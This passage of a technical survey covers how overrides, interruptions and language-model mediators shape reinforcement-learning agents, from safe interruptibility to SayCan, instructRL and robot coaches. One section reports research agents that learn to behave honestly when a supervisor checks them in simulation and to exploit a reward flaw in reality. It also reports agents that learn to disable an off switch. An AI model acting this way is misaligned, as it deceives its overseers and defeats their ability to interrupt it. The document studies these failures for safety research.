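where R is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The proof that it ignores overrides takes only a few lines. P_A appears nowhere in the equation, so the equation is identical to that of the same environment without overrides. That equation has a single solution, and a policy that always takes the highest-valued action under it is optimal for the environment without overrides. Data collected under a mediator do not spoil this result, because a record of what happened after "right" is accurate no matter who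 chose right. The virtual policy value is safe for the same reason: its equation is the ordinary one for judging a policy, and P_A does not appear in it either.

Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning reaches this solution as long as every action is executed in every state infinitely often during training. A mediator that always forces right breaks that condition because left is never executed. If the early estimate for left were 12, no experience would correct it, and Q-learning would keep proposing left.

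Under empirical policy value, the agent predicts the future with overrides included but chooses its current action as though nobody would interfere with it. Langlois and Everitt construct a small environment in which no policy satisfies this objective. Both policy-value objectives correspond to versions of Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed.

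They tested four algorithms in an environment built to separate the objectives. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives a reward of -3. To guarantee exploration, the environment swaps the agent's first choice 10% of the time. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same policy. The last column below follows from the environment's rules.

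| Algorithm | Preferred task | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose the real task and completed it honestly would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy, which maximises reward directly by comparing whole policies, earns more by learning behaviour that keeps the supervisor from intervening, so some objectives reward avoiding the override. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring agents may be preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

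Two further tests used simplified versions of small grid environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. No algorithm behaved well in both tests, because each either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them. A designer can get good behavior in both by choosing which actions to record. If the log in the whisky test contained the moves the agent intended, Q-learning would treat the randomness as a property of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky.

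*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed such differences to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt reject that explanation because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. They argue that the differences depend on which next action the algorithm uses in its update.

They did not test PPO, but their scheme suggests that it resembles empirical policy value when the log contains executed actions. PPO estimates advantages from recorded rewards, which include whatever the mediator earned later in the episode. Suppose an aircraft can fly to area A, where the mediator usually takes over and earns 10 but the policy alone would earn 2.8, or to area B, where the policy earns 5 by itself. The recorded returns favour A, so the policy learns to fly there. When the mediator is removed, the policy earns 2.8 instead of the 5 available in B. This is a worse kind of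 dependence than failing to improve, because training has moved the policy towards situations it cannot handle alone.

### Interruptions that leave no trace

The theory of overrides began with emergency stops. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. Going out for a box therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The owner meant to protect the robot from the rain but unintentionally changed which task it learns to do.

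Orseau and Armstrong call a policy *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not stop it from becoming optimal in the long run for the uninterrupted task. They model an interruption as a temporary replacement policy, much like a mediator's override. They prove that Q-learning has this property and show that Sarsa does not. They also show that a simple change gives Sarsa the property, essentially by using the policy's own choice for the next action.

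The proof for Q-learning depends on some interruptions failing, because otherwise the agent might never try certain actions in certain states. Even when someone has pressed the button, the scheme carries out the interruption only with probability θ, which starts below 1 and rises towards 1 over training. An emergency stop that works only most of the time is acceptable in a simulator but much less so for a physical agent near a cliff.

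*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) examines the same gap for supervisors that block actions. In one example, an agent on a four-by-four grid may move right only after two consecutive moves up, so it can never try moving right from the lower two rows. If the rule only forbids moving right twice in a row, the agent can still try every action in every position, because whether a move is allowed depends on how the agent arrived. Chen gives an exact condition for when an agent under such a supervisor can still learn the optimal policy, but it applies only to known environments without chance events, which excludes wildfires. A cooldown may still have a similar benefit by accident, because it depends on a timer instead of a location. An aircraft may therefore pass over the same spot sometimes under override and sometimes under its own policy.

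With several agents, making each one safely interruptible is not enough, because an agent can also learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars and reduces their reward, so Bob's car, which is never interrupted itself, learns to follow too closely. Adam can then no longer brake when there is snow on the road.

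El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the goal of an optimal policy with two conditions, because an optimal policy is hard to define when each agent's best choice depends on the others. Interruptions must still let agents try every action in every state infinitely often, and they must not affect the update an agent makes after a given state and action. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet both conditions with a suitable update rule such as Q-learning. Agents that observe only their own actions cannot, even in a game with a single state, because they attribute the results of a teammate's interrupted behaviour to their own actions. If these agents receive a signal whenever an interruption occurs, they can delete the affected steps, and El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining experience follows the same probabilities as experience without interruptions.

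The firefighting aircraft resemble the second kind of agent. Each receives eight numbers, which include nothing about its teammates or whether the mediator is steering them. Even an aircraft that was never overridden would be learning in a fire that the mediator had changed by steering its teammates, so a correction applied only to an aircraft's own overridden steps is incomplete.

### When the agent should ignore an override

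A temporary safety stop should not affect what the agent learns. The owner of the warehouse robot wants it to go outside again on a dry day, and the person at the off switch wants the switch to keep working. Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa suits that purpose. But if the same mediator will override the agent throughout its working life, ignoring the overrides is wasteful. The policy may as well learn to work with the mediator, as long as nobody later deploys it alone.

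When the mediator overrides an action to guide the agent, Q-learning still learns from the result, regardless of who chose the action. If the mediator forces the agent to go right and the agent receives 10, Q-learning records that going right is worth 10. If its estimate for left is lower, the agent will then choose right without being forced. This is what a designer would want from a mediator that shows the agent a better way to earn the same reward.

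Overriding fails to teach the agent when the person's instruction expresses a goal that the reward leaves out. Suppose an officer wants the trees around the village wetted, under the aircraft experiment's rewards. Through Q-learning, the agent would learn that wetting a tree earns almost nothing compared with putting out a burning one, and it would return to the burning trees as soon as the mediator stopped overriding it. No correction for off-policy data can help, because the algorithm is learning the reward correctly. To make such guidance last, the designer has to change the reward, train the policy to copy the mediator, or give the policy the directive as an input.

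Siedler and Gemp want interventions during training to adapt the agents to the user's needs, so they intend the guidance to have a lasting effect on the agents' behavior. A safety officer who used the same mechanism to turn an aircraft away from a passing helicopter would not want the effect to last. If both kinds of override are logged together without labels, no training method can treat them differently.

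### Remedies and their costs

Importance weights scale each update by the policy's probability of choosing the action, divided by the probability that the mediator executes it. In the example, the mediator always executes right, so the weight for right is 0.1 / 1, and the gradient falls from 6.48 to 0.648. The correct gradient is 0.72. The missing 0.072 comes from the times when the policy would have gone left, which weighting can't recover because left is never executed. The calculation also assumes a value estimate of 2.8. This estimate has to describe the policy without the mediator, so it needs its own correction.

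The importance weights become useless over long overrides. Even if the policy would have made each of the mediator's moves with probability 0.9, the combined weight for a 120-step flight would be 0.9¹²⁰, or about three in a million. Capping or shortening the product makes learning more stable but brings back some of the bias. For continuous steering, the weight isn't defined unless the script adds randomness, because the policy has zero probability of producing exactly the script's number.

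A simpler option is to leave overridden steps out of the update. If 60% of steps are overridden, a batch of 9,000 shrinks to 3,600, and the discarded steps may be the most informative. The designer must also cut off the returns of earlier steps at the point where the mediator takes over, or they will include rewards the mediator earned. The remaining steps are still an unusual sample. An aircraft that always regains control near the fire will practise dropping water but get little practice at flying there. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof is compatible with this warning because it covers one specific way of deleting steps, for agents that store a separate value for each state and action and can explore everything.

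A **separate imitation loss** explicitly trains the policy to copy the mediator. PPO trains on the steps that the policy chose, and a second term raises the probability of the mediator's action on the other steps. In the example, the gradient of this second term starts at 1 − p = 0.9 and shrinks only as the policy learns to choose right, so it remains when the advantage reaches zero. It also works for goals that the reward omits. But the policy learns the mediator's mistakes too, and some of the strategies in the aircraft experiment were poor. The policy's input also leaves out the mediator's target. If the mediator steers hard left for one target and hard right for another when the policy's input is the same, a policy that learns a single average will fly straight ahead.

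Gradually reducing the overrides during training avoids the standstill at b = 1 and gives the policy a growing share of the decisions. The value estimate gradually comes to describe the policy alone. However, the team performs worse for a period than it would with full assistance, and the designer has to guess how quickly to reduce the overrides. The policy loses help before it has learned anything from it if the reduction is too fast, while most of the training takes place under conditions that will not exist later if it is too slow. Orseau and Armstrong's schedule instead moves towards interruptions that always work, because their operator never gives up control.

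None of these methods makes it safe to skip the test with the mediator switched off. The test requires extra episodes and, outside a simulator, carries some risk, but running it at intervals throughout training would reveal whether the policy had stopped improving despite a high assisted score.

### A robot policy trained on coached successes

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *CoachSI* on a robot policy that learns with a language model's help. The policy controls a simulated kitchen robot and can do single steps, such as picking up a mug, but often stalls in tasks that require several. A coach, Qwen3.8-27B, uses camera images to select the next unfinished step from a list prepared for each task. That step temporarily replaces the task instruction. The coach never outputs a movement, so it does not override the policy in the strict sense. The policy chose every recorded action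 under whichever instruction it had at the time.

Tao and colleagues train the policy on the successful coached attempts. They first replace the coach's step-by-step instructions with the original task instruction, so each example pairs that one sentence with the whole task carried out. The training is supervised, with no reward and no PPO. It changes only the part of the policy that predicts the coming video frames, not the part that turns the prediction into movement. After training, the policy runs without the coach.

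The evaluation covered 18 tasks in kitchens that were not used to collect the data, with 1,080 episodes per policy:

| Policy | Coach present in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 47.4% |
| Original | Yes | 41.9% |
| Trained on extra human demonstrations | No | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | No | 51.9% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach sees images only | No | 56.8% |
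| Trained on coached successes, coach reads the simulator's state | No | 59.3% |

The original policy did worse with the coach than alone. The image-only coach rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy failed by itself, which would have raised the success rate by about 15 points. For the rate to fall to 41.9% instead, the policy must have failed with coaching in around 43% of the episodes it had completed alone. Some of those might have failed on a second attempt anyway, but Tao and colleagues also attribute the loss to the coach redirecting episodes that were going well. In a separate test on stalled robots, naming the wrong step led to lower task success than leaving the instruction unchanged.

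The coach was nevertheless a good source of training data, because the method kept only its successes. A third of the 694 coached successes started from situations where the policy alone had failed. The policy's own attempts produced more successes, 794, but training on an equal amount of data from them gave a smaller gain. The better of the two coached versions beat self-training by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.7). The version with the image-only coach beat it by 4.8 points, with a lower bound of 0.6.

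Relabelling mattered as much as the coach. When the training data kept the coach's step-by-step instructions, unassisted success was only 51.7%, about the same as with no coach. The policy had presumably learned to follow those instructions better, but it did not receive them at test time. An imitation loss for the aircraft would have the same problem if the policy received the mediator's targets during training and had to fly without them later.

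CoachSI's method depends on knowing which attempts succeeded, and the simulator supplies that information. A fire crew would find it harder to judge whether a particular flight helped. Training and testing also used the same 18 tasks, with only the kitchens changed, and Tao and colleagues do not report how the trained policy performs with the coach present. Their results still show that an assisted score is a poor measure of what a policy can learn from assistance. The coach's score of 41.9% would have been a reason to discard it, but it produced the best training data in the experiment.

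## Robots that weigh a language model's suggestions against learned skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, took a more cautious approach with a kitchen robot called SayCan than an override, which replaces the agent's action whether or not the replacement is likely to work. Before each step, a language model scores how useful each of the robot's skills would be for the person's request, and a value function scores how likely that skill is to succeed from where the robot stands. The robot then runs the skill with the highest product of the two scores. Many later systems also have a language model propose steps for trained skills to carry out, but not all check whether they are feasible.

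### Usefulness multiplied by feasibility

SayCan has a fixed list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge". For an instruction i, a state s and a skill with label ℓ, the rule is

score(ℓ) = p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ)

The first factor comes from the mediator, a language model. Language models usually write text word by word, but they can also calculate how probable a given text is as a continuation. Ahn and colleagues present the instruction as a dialogue between a person and a robot, and the model calculates the probability of each skill's label as the robot's next step. The model therefore cannot suggest a skill that the robot lacks. The second factor is a value in the usual sense, an expected return. If a skill earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting, its value equals its probability of success.

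Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that a skill that succeeds makes progress on the instruction with probability p(ℓ | i), and that a skill that fails makes no progress.

Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and the robot has no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
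| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

"Pick up the sponge" has the highest usefulness score, but SayCan doesn't choose it because the robot can't see a sponge yet and so can't pick one up. Once the robot has found a sponge, SayCan adds "find a sponge" to the dialogue and scores every skill again. Picking up the sponge now has a good chance of success, so SayCan chooses it. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product of usefulness and chance of success.

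### What the robot learned, and how

SayCan uses reinforcement learning only to learn the success score for picking up objects, mostly in a simulator whose images a neural network had made more realistic. When the robot picks something up, its arm follows a policy trained by imitation. Operators recorded 68,000 demonstrations on ten robots over 11 months, and Ahn and colleagues added 12,000 successful attempts by earlier policies. The robot uses conventional motion planning to put objects down and drive to locations.

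Ahn and colleagues used imitation policies to move the arm because they succeeded more often at the time than policies trained with reinforcement learning. The value function therefore estimates how well the reinforcement learning policy would do, even though the imitation policy carries out the movement. Both policies may usually be able to reach the same apples, but they won't necessarily fail in the same situations.

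The other success scores are simple rules. Putting an object down always scores 1, on the assumption that the language model will suggest it only after the robot has picked something up. "Done" scores 0.1, so that the robot stops if nothing else is feasible. The score for driving is supposed to depend on distance, up to 100 metres, but the printed formula omits the distance and always gives 1. If the intended score falls linearly with distance, a counter five metres away would score 0.95. Within a kitchen, then, the success score varies much only for picking things up.

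### Results in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five locations. The mediator was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Three people judged whether each plan was right for the instruction and whether the robot carried it out, and two had to agree.

| Setup | Correct plan | Successful execution |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen used for training | 84% | 74% |
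| SayCan, real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Language model's score only | 67% | Not reported |
| Language model writes freely, nearest skill runs | 74% | Not reported |
| No planner, nearest known command runs | Not reported | 9% |
| No planner, policy receives the whole instruction | Not reported | 0% |

This robot needed a mediator because its imitation policy could respond to "pick up the apple" but not to a request that required several steps, as the last two rows show.

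The success scores also helped, raising the share of correct plans from 67% to 84%. Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that grounding the language model in this way nearly doubles performance, but it would be more accurate to say that it halved the errors. The largest gain, from 2 to 7 correct plans out of 11, was on instructions that depend on the robot's current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot may already be holding it.

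Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the success scores. In the mock kitchen, where 16 plans failed, that is about ten failures from the language model and six from the scores. The language model often stopped too early on long tasks, for example after bringing the first of two objects. It also handled negation poorly, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Bringing an apple is easy for the robot, so the success scores would not prevent this error. Having the model write a short explanation before scoring the skills helped in the examples they give.

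A correct plan did not guarantee success. In the real kitchen, wrong plans lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, and failures during execution lowered it by another 21. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them, mainly because it failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully. A better language model can still help. When they replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller model, and kept the same skills, correct plans fell to 70% and successful executions to 61%.

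### What the product cannot do

The robot can choose an irrelevant skill over a useful one that looks infeasible. Suppose a person asks it to throw away an apple that is mostly hidden behind a cereal box. Multiplying usefulness by feasibility might give "pick up the apple" a score of 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 and "pick up the coke can" a score of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The apple's usefulness score is 12 times the can's, but the can's feasibility score is 18 times the apple's, so the robot picks up the can. A minimum usefulness score would prevent this, but the rule has none. Giving "done" a feasibility score of 0.1 does not help either, because "done" also needs a reasonable usefulness score to be chosen.

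Doubling every success score would not change the robot's choice, because only the order of the scores matters after they are multiplied by usefulness. But if the scores for one kind of skill are too low, the robot will avoid that skill even when it would work. Ahn and colleagues had this problem with picking up objects. The learned values ranged from about 0.2 when a pick was impossible to 0.5 when it succeeded, so they rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1. Otherwise, even a pick that was sure to succeed would have scored half as much as putting something down. They chose the limits by trial and error, and a new kitchen or camera might require different ones.

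The usefulness scores have a similar weakness because they depend on the wording of the labels. Ahn and colleagues found that misspelling a word or writing "a" instead of "an" could cause problems.

The rule also doesn't account for how much harm a failure causes. Dropping a full glass and failing to reach it both count as no progress, so a skill with a 20% chance of breaking something scores the same as one with a 20% chance of doing nothing. A robot that handles knives or hot drinks would need a separate penalty for harmful outcomes.

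A failed skill can also make the dialogue inaccurate, because SayCan adds each skill's label after running it, whether or not it worked. If the gripper misses the sponge, the dialogue still implies that the robot has it, and the language model is likely to favour "bring it to you". Driving to the person is feasible, so the robot may arrive without the sponge. Song and colleagues describe a successor, Inner Monologue, that feeds human comments and the result of each step back to the planner.

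The robot can only carry out requests that fit its skill list. If it can only find, pick up, carry and put down objects, it can't carry a cup more slowly or keep away from the glasses. It also can't ask which drink the person meant unless asking is on the list. Adding a skill requires a working executor, a success score and preferably an example in the language model's prompt. Song and colleagues mention Grounded Decoding, a later method that relaxes the fixed list by combining the two kinds of score while the language model generates text.

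### Using the instruction during training

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, applied a similar combination to training. In cooperative games, several conventions, such as those for what a hint means, may work equally well, and two agents that learn together can settle on any of them. A person who then plays with one of these agents doesn't know which convention it uses. Hu and Sadigh's method, instructRL, lets a person state the convention in advance.

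A language model receives the instruction and a short description of the situation and assigns a probability p(a) to each available action. During training and play, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λ log p(a)

where λ is a weight. SayCan's rule has a similar form, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, but its two terms always count equally. In instructRL, the designer chooses how much the instruction should count.

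The language model's term affects which actions the agent takes and which next action the Q-learning update assumes, but Q still estimates the game's unchanged reward. Using the same rule for both choices avoids the mismatch that overrides cause. Hu and Sadigh also built a PPO version, which penalises the policy for moving away from the language model's probabilities. In both versions, the final policy comes from reinforcement learning.

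Hu and Sadigh's first test is a small game called Say-Select. Alice can see which of five balls are worth +1 and which −1, but Bob cannot. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Once Bob collects a ball, its value becomes −1. Bob could learn to take ball 3 whenever Alice says "1", and they would score just as well as with a more natural code. Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to score his actions.

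In all ten runs, Bob learned to take the ball that Alice named and to stop when she repeated a number. The instruction didn't cover stopping, and the language model received only Alice's latest number, so Bob must have learned when to stop from the rewards. An incomplete instruction can therefore still be useful if the agent can work out the rest.

The second test is Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Two players try to play cards of five colours in rising order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can tell each other the colour or rank of cards, but hints are limited, and the team scores zero after three wrong plays. Hu and Sadigh trained some agents to treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card and others to treat a rank hint that way. For each possible action, GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to whether the agent should take it, given the instruction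 and the partner's last move. Hu and Sadigh stored all the answers before training, so the agents never had to wait for the language model.

The instructed agents followed their conventions and scored almost as well with each other as ordinary agents did. With Q-learning, the averages were 23.78 for colour and 23.92 for rank, compared with 23.96 without an instruction. Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions:

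| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning agent | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person not shown the instruction | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person shown the instruction | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

The instruction helped only when the person knew it. Almost all of the improvement came from losing fewer games, since a lost game scores zero. In the games the teams finished, the averages work out to 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8. With a shared convention, players were much less likely to misunderstand a hint and ruin the game.

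This is strong evidence for telling people how an agent plays, but weaker evidence for instructing it in ordinary language, because the participants read the instructions but did not write them. Hu and Sadigh also did not test an ordinary agent with a written description of its habits. That might have helped too, although the agent mixed colour and rank hints and would have been harder to describe.

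### How much the instruction should count

The weight λ determines how much expected reward the agent will give up to follow the instruction. The language model's preferred action a beats another action b when

λ log(p(a) / p(b)) > Q(b) − Q(a)

If the language model gives action a a probability of 0.6 and action b a probability of 0.2, the logarithm of their ratio is about 1.1. With λ = 0.25, the agent chooses a as long as doing so loses less than 0.27 points. With λ = 5, it will give up as much as 5.5 points, so it may follow the instruction even when this ruins the game. With λ = 0.01, the instruction changes the agent's choice only when the two actions are almost equally good, and early in training the agent may settle on another convention before the instruction has any effect.

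In Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh started with a moderate weight that made a "yes" from GPT-3.5 worth 0.15 points more than a "no". They halved the weight at regular intervals, so the difference was below 0.01 by the last stage of training. By then, the agent had learned a convention around the instruction, and following it was usually also the best way to score.

The small weight also limits the damage from the language model's mistakes. When the instructions were worded more simply, GPT-3.5 got about 3% of the questions wrong, but agents trained with those answers played almost as well with the original agents as the original agents played with each other. When Hu and Sadigh flipped answers at random, the agents did not play noticeably worse with 10% to 15% of the answers wrong.

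Hu and Sadigh added the language model's term to a trained Q-learning agent without training it further, and this worked poorly. As the term's weight increased, the agent played steadily worse with copies of itself. With an instructed partner, a small weight raised the average score only from 21.13 to 21.30 for the rank instruction and from 21.86 to 22.04 for the colour instruction. The agent's Q-values still reflect the old convention, so an action that fits the new one may look bad, or even be bad if the agent follows the old convention on its next turn.

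An agent therefore has to retrain for each new instruction. One Q-learning run in Hanabi used 32 million games (250,000 batches of 128), which is acceptable only for conventions agreed in advance. SayCan can accept a new request at any time because its skills keep the same meaning under every instruction. The Overcooked agent discussed later applies a similar scoring rule while it plays.

### Simpler instructions for a more general policy

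More recent robots often don't need a fixed skill list. The mediator writes short, free-form commands, and a vision-language-action policy executes them. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a high-level model takes in images and text and breaks a complex request into simple commands, which a second model of nearly the same design carries out. A request for a sandwich might become "open the bread bag" and then "pick up two slices".

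*τ0-VLA* (2026) describes this arrangement formally. At time t, the high-level policy produces a subtask c, and the low-level policy uses it to choose the next H actions:

(a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}) = π(o_t, s_t, c_t)

Here o is the set of camera views and s is the state of the robot's own body. The subtask plays the same role as one of SayCan's labels, but it is an input to the policy, so the policy can respond to commands outside a fixed list. How well it responds depends on its training. The low-level model in *Hi Robot* produces movements by flow matching, which fits a model to examples, so it learns by imitation rather than by maximising a reward.

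Many of these systems no longer use SayCan's second factor, the estimate of whether the robot can carry out a skill. In *Hi Robot*, the two models are trained separately, and only the training examples give either one information about the other's abilities. The high-level model may therefore issue a command that sounds simple but that the robot cannot carry out. Tao and colleagues found with their coach that a more detailed command does not necessarily help.

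Some systems replace the success score with instructions to the language model. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) prompts the model for one command that the robot can complete within ten seconds and instructs it to judge the robot's abilities from the robot's earlier steps. The time limit should also keep the robot from following an outdated command for long. But a judgement from a few past steps is much less direct than a value learned from many attempts, and if the robot has not yet tried to open a drawer, those steps provide no evidence about whether it can. The high-level policy in *τ0-VLA* can instead use a world model, which predicts what will happen next, to guide extra computation before it chooses a subtask.

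Free-form commands also create a second opportunity for misunderstanding, because the mediator's command may be ambiguous to the executor just as the person's instruction may be ambiguous to the mediator. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) compares the alternatives. Code is precise but brittle, while a picture of the desired result is informative but hard to produce. Most designers currently choose language, partly because the underlying models already use it.

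### Do the commands match the movements?

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce the second kind of misunderstanding. The mediator is a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters, and the executor is SmolVLA, a small policy trained by imitation. The data show a robot arm pushing coloured blocks into arrangements such as a vertical line, with human descriptions of the individual pushes.

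They first trained a separate model to judge whether a description fits an image and a short movement. The robot system then generated several pairs of commands and movements for the same situation, and the separate model scored each pair. The mediator learned to make the command in the highest-scoring pair more likely than the one in the lowest-scoring pair, while the executor stayed unchanged.

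The results on recorded episodes do not show a clear benefit. BLEU, which measures word overlap with the human descriptions, fell from 0.111 to 0.063. This may be harmless, since differently worded commands can mean the same thing. The average movement error hardly changed, from 0.164 to 0.163. Wulff and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as ordinary supervised training and could reduce the need for human descriptions. However, both the model that scores the pairs and the mediator, before its extra training, learned from human descriptions.

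The test may also be unable to detect an improvement. It measured how closely the direction of the predicted movements matched the recorded ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The averages were between −0.044 and −0.035 with commands from the mediator, and the result was still only −0.029 with the human descriptions. If the executor moves in the wrong direction even with the correct command, better commands can't improve its movements much. The paper does not report how often the robot completed a task.

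Even a perfect match between command and movement would not show that the robot did what the person wanted. In Wulff and colleagues' architecture, the scoring model compares the low-level command with the image and the movement. If a person asks for a vertical line and the robot says "push the red block left" and does so, the pair can score well even if the push spoils the line. Their method is better suited to their stated aim of making a robot describe its own movements accurately than to detecting when the robot has misunderstood a request.

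### Choosing between trained controllers

*Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, by Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, describes a system that again gives the language model numerical estimates. The system, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, controls the heat pump of a simulated house. The reward is based on keeping the temperature comfortable and the electricity bill low. Every five minutes, four controllers trained by reinforcement learning each propose a heating or cooling level. Two use on-policy methods, PPO and A2C, and two use off-policy methods, SAC and DDPG.

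The language model receives the temperature, forecasts of prices and target temperatures, and each controller's proposal and the immediate reward it would earn. In one mode it chooses a controller, and in the other it assigns weights to two controllers, which the system uses to average their proposals. If the language model twice returns an invalid answer, PPO takes over for that step. The controllers do not learn during this process, so the language model's choices cannot affect their training.

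Average rewards over ten simulated days were:

| Language model | Chooses one controller | Blends two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 232.7 | 228.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 231.3 | 224.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 208.4 | 216.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 204.5 | 206.4 |

PPO alone earned 221.4. The best combination improved on it by 5.1%, a gain of 11.4 points when compared on the same ten days (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 18.4). But both small models did worse than PPO alone in both modes, so a weak mediator can make a good controller perform worse even when it chooses only among trained policies. Blending helped the small models and hurt the large ones, perhaps because averaging softens a bad choice but also dilutes a good one. Averaging is reasonable for heating levels, but it could make a vehicle hit an obstacle if one controller steers left around it and the other steers right.

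The language models took between 1 and 3.3 seconds per decision, compared with 14 milliseconds for a controller alone. Decisions are five minutes apart, so this delay does not matter.

No resident gives an instruction in this experiment, so it tests the choice between controllers but not the translation of a person's wishes. It also lacks a simple baseline, such as a rule that always picks the proposal with the highest immediate reward. The prompt lists these rewards, but PPO alone does not have them. The language model might do better than the rule by using the price forecast, for instance by heating the house before electricity becomes expensive, when the immediate reward would favour waiting. Testing the rule on the same ten days would show how much of the 5.1% comes from the language model and how much from comparing four proposals before acting.

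## A driving agent that receives the instruction as an input

A directive can also enter the policy as an extra input, alongside its other observations. *Towards Human-Centric Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that works this way. A language model reads the passenger's request and passes a directive to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which drives the car. The directive never replaces the policy's actions, so it doesn't cause the mismatch in the training data that overrides do. But the input appears to hold only the passenger's preferred lane, even though the paper's first example of a request is about speed.

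### From a request to a lane

The car drives in highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator. At each step, the policy picks one of five actions: slow down, cruise, speed up, or change lane to the left or right. An ordinary controller then handles the steering and acceleration. The policy observes a table with a row of five numbers for the car and for each nearby vehicle. The first four are the vehicle's position along and across the road and its speed in each direction. The fifth is a desired position across the road, which is the passenger's preference in the car's own row and the vehicle's current position in every other row.

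A request reaches the road in seven steps:

1. *Scene description.* A program turns the road layout and the nearest vehicles' positions and speeds into a short text.
2. *Retrieval.* The system searches a memory bank for earlier scenes that resemble this one, along with the decisions made in them.
3. *Reasoning.* GPT-4o-mini receives the request, the scene and the retrieved examples, and reasons step by step about what would be safe and what the passenger wants.
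4. *Parsing.* A parser extracts a structured directive from the model's answer.
5. *Insertion.* The directive overwrites the fifth number in the car's own row.
6. *Action choice.* A small neural network computes a probability for each of the five actions.
7. *Safety mask.* A final check compares the chosen action with current distances, speeds and lane occupancy before the controller carries it out.

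The memory bank gives the mediator a history, but the system searches it for scenes similar to the current one. If a passenger says "do that again", the most similar scene may come from a different trip.

### Why the policy responds to the directive

To make the policy use this input, Xu and colleagues put a random lane position in the slot at the start of each training episode and included a reward term for being in that position. Other terms penalised collisions and abrupt manoeuvres and encouraged speed. The policy could have learned to drive in one lane without using the slot if the lane had never changed, and it would have learned to ignore the slot as noise if the lane had varied without affecting the reward.

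The technique is older than large language models. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the general form, in which each episode starts with a random goal that determines the reward and that the agent receives as an input at every step. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that random goals work with ordinary policy-gradient training only if the agent receives informative rewards often enough. A lane preference easily meets this condition, because the car can earn the reward at every step and is never more than a few lane changes from the preferred lane.

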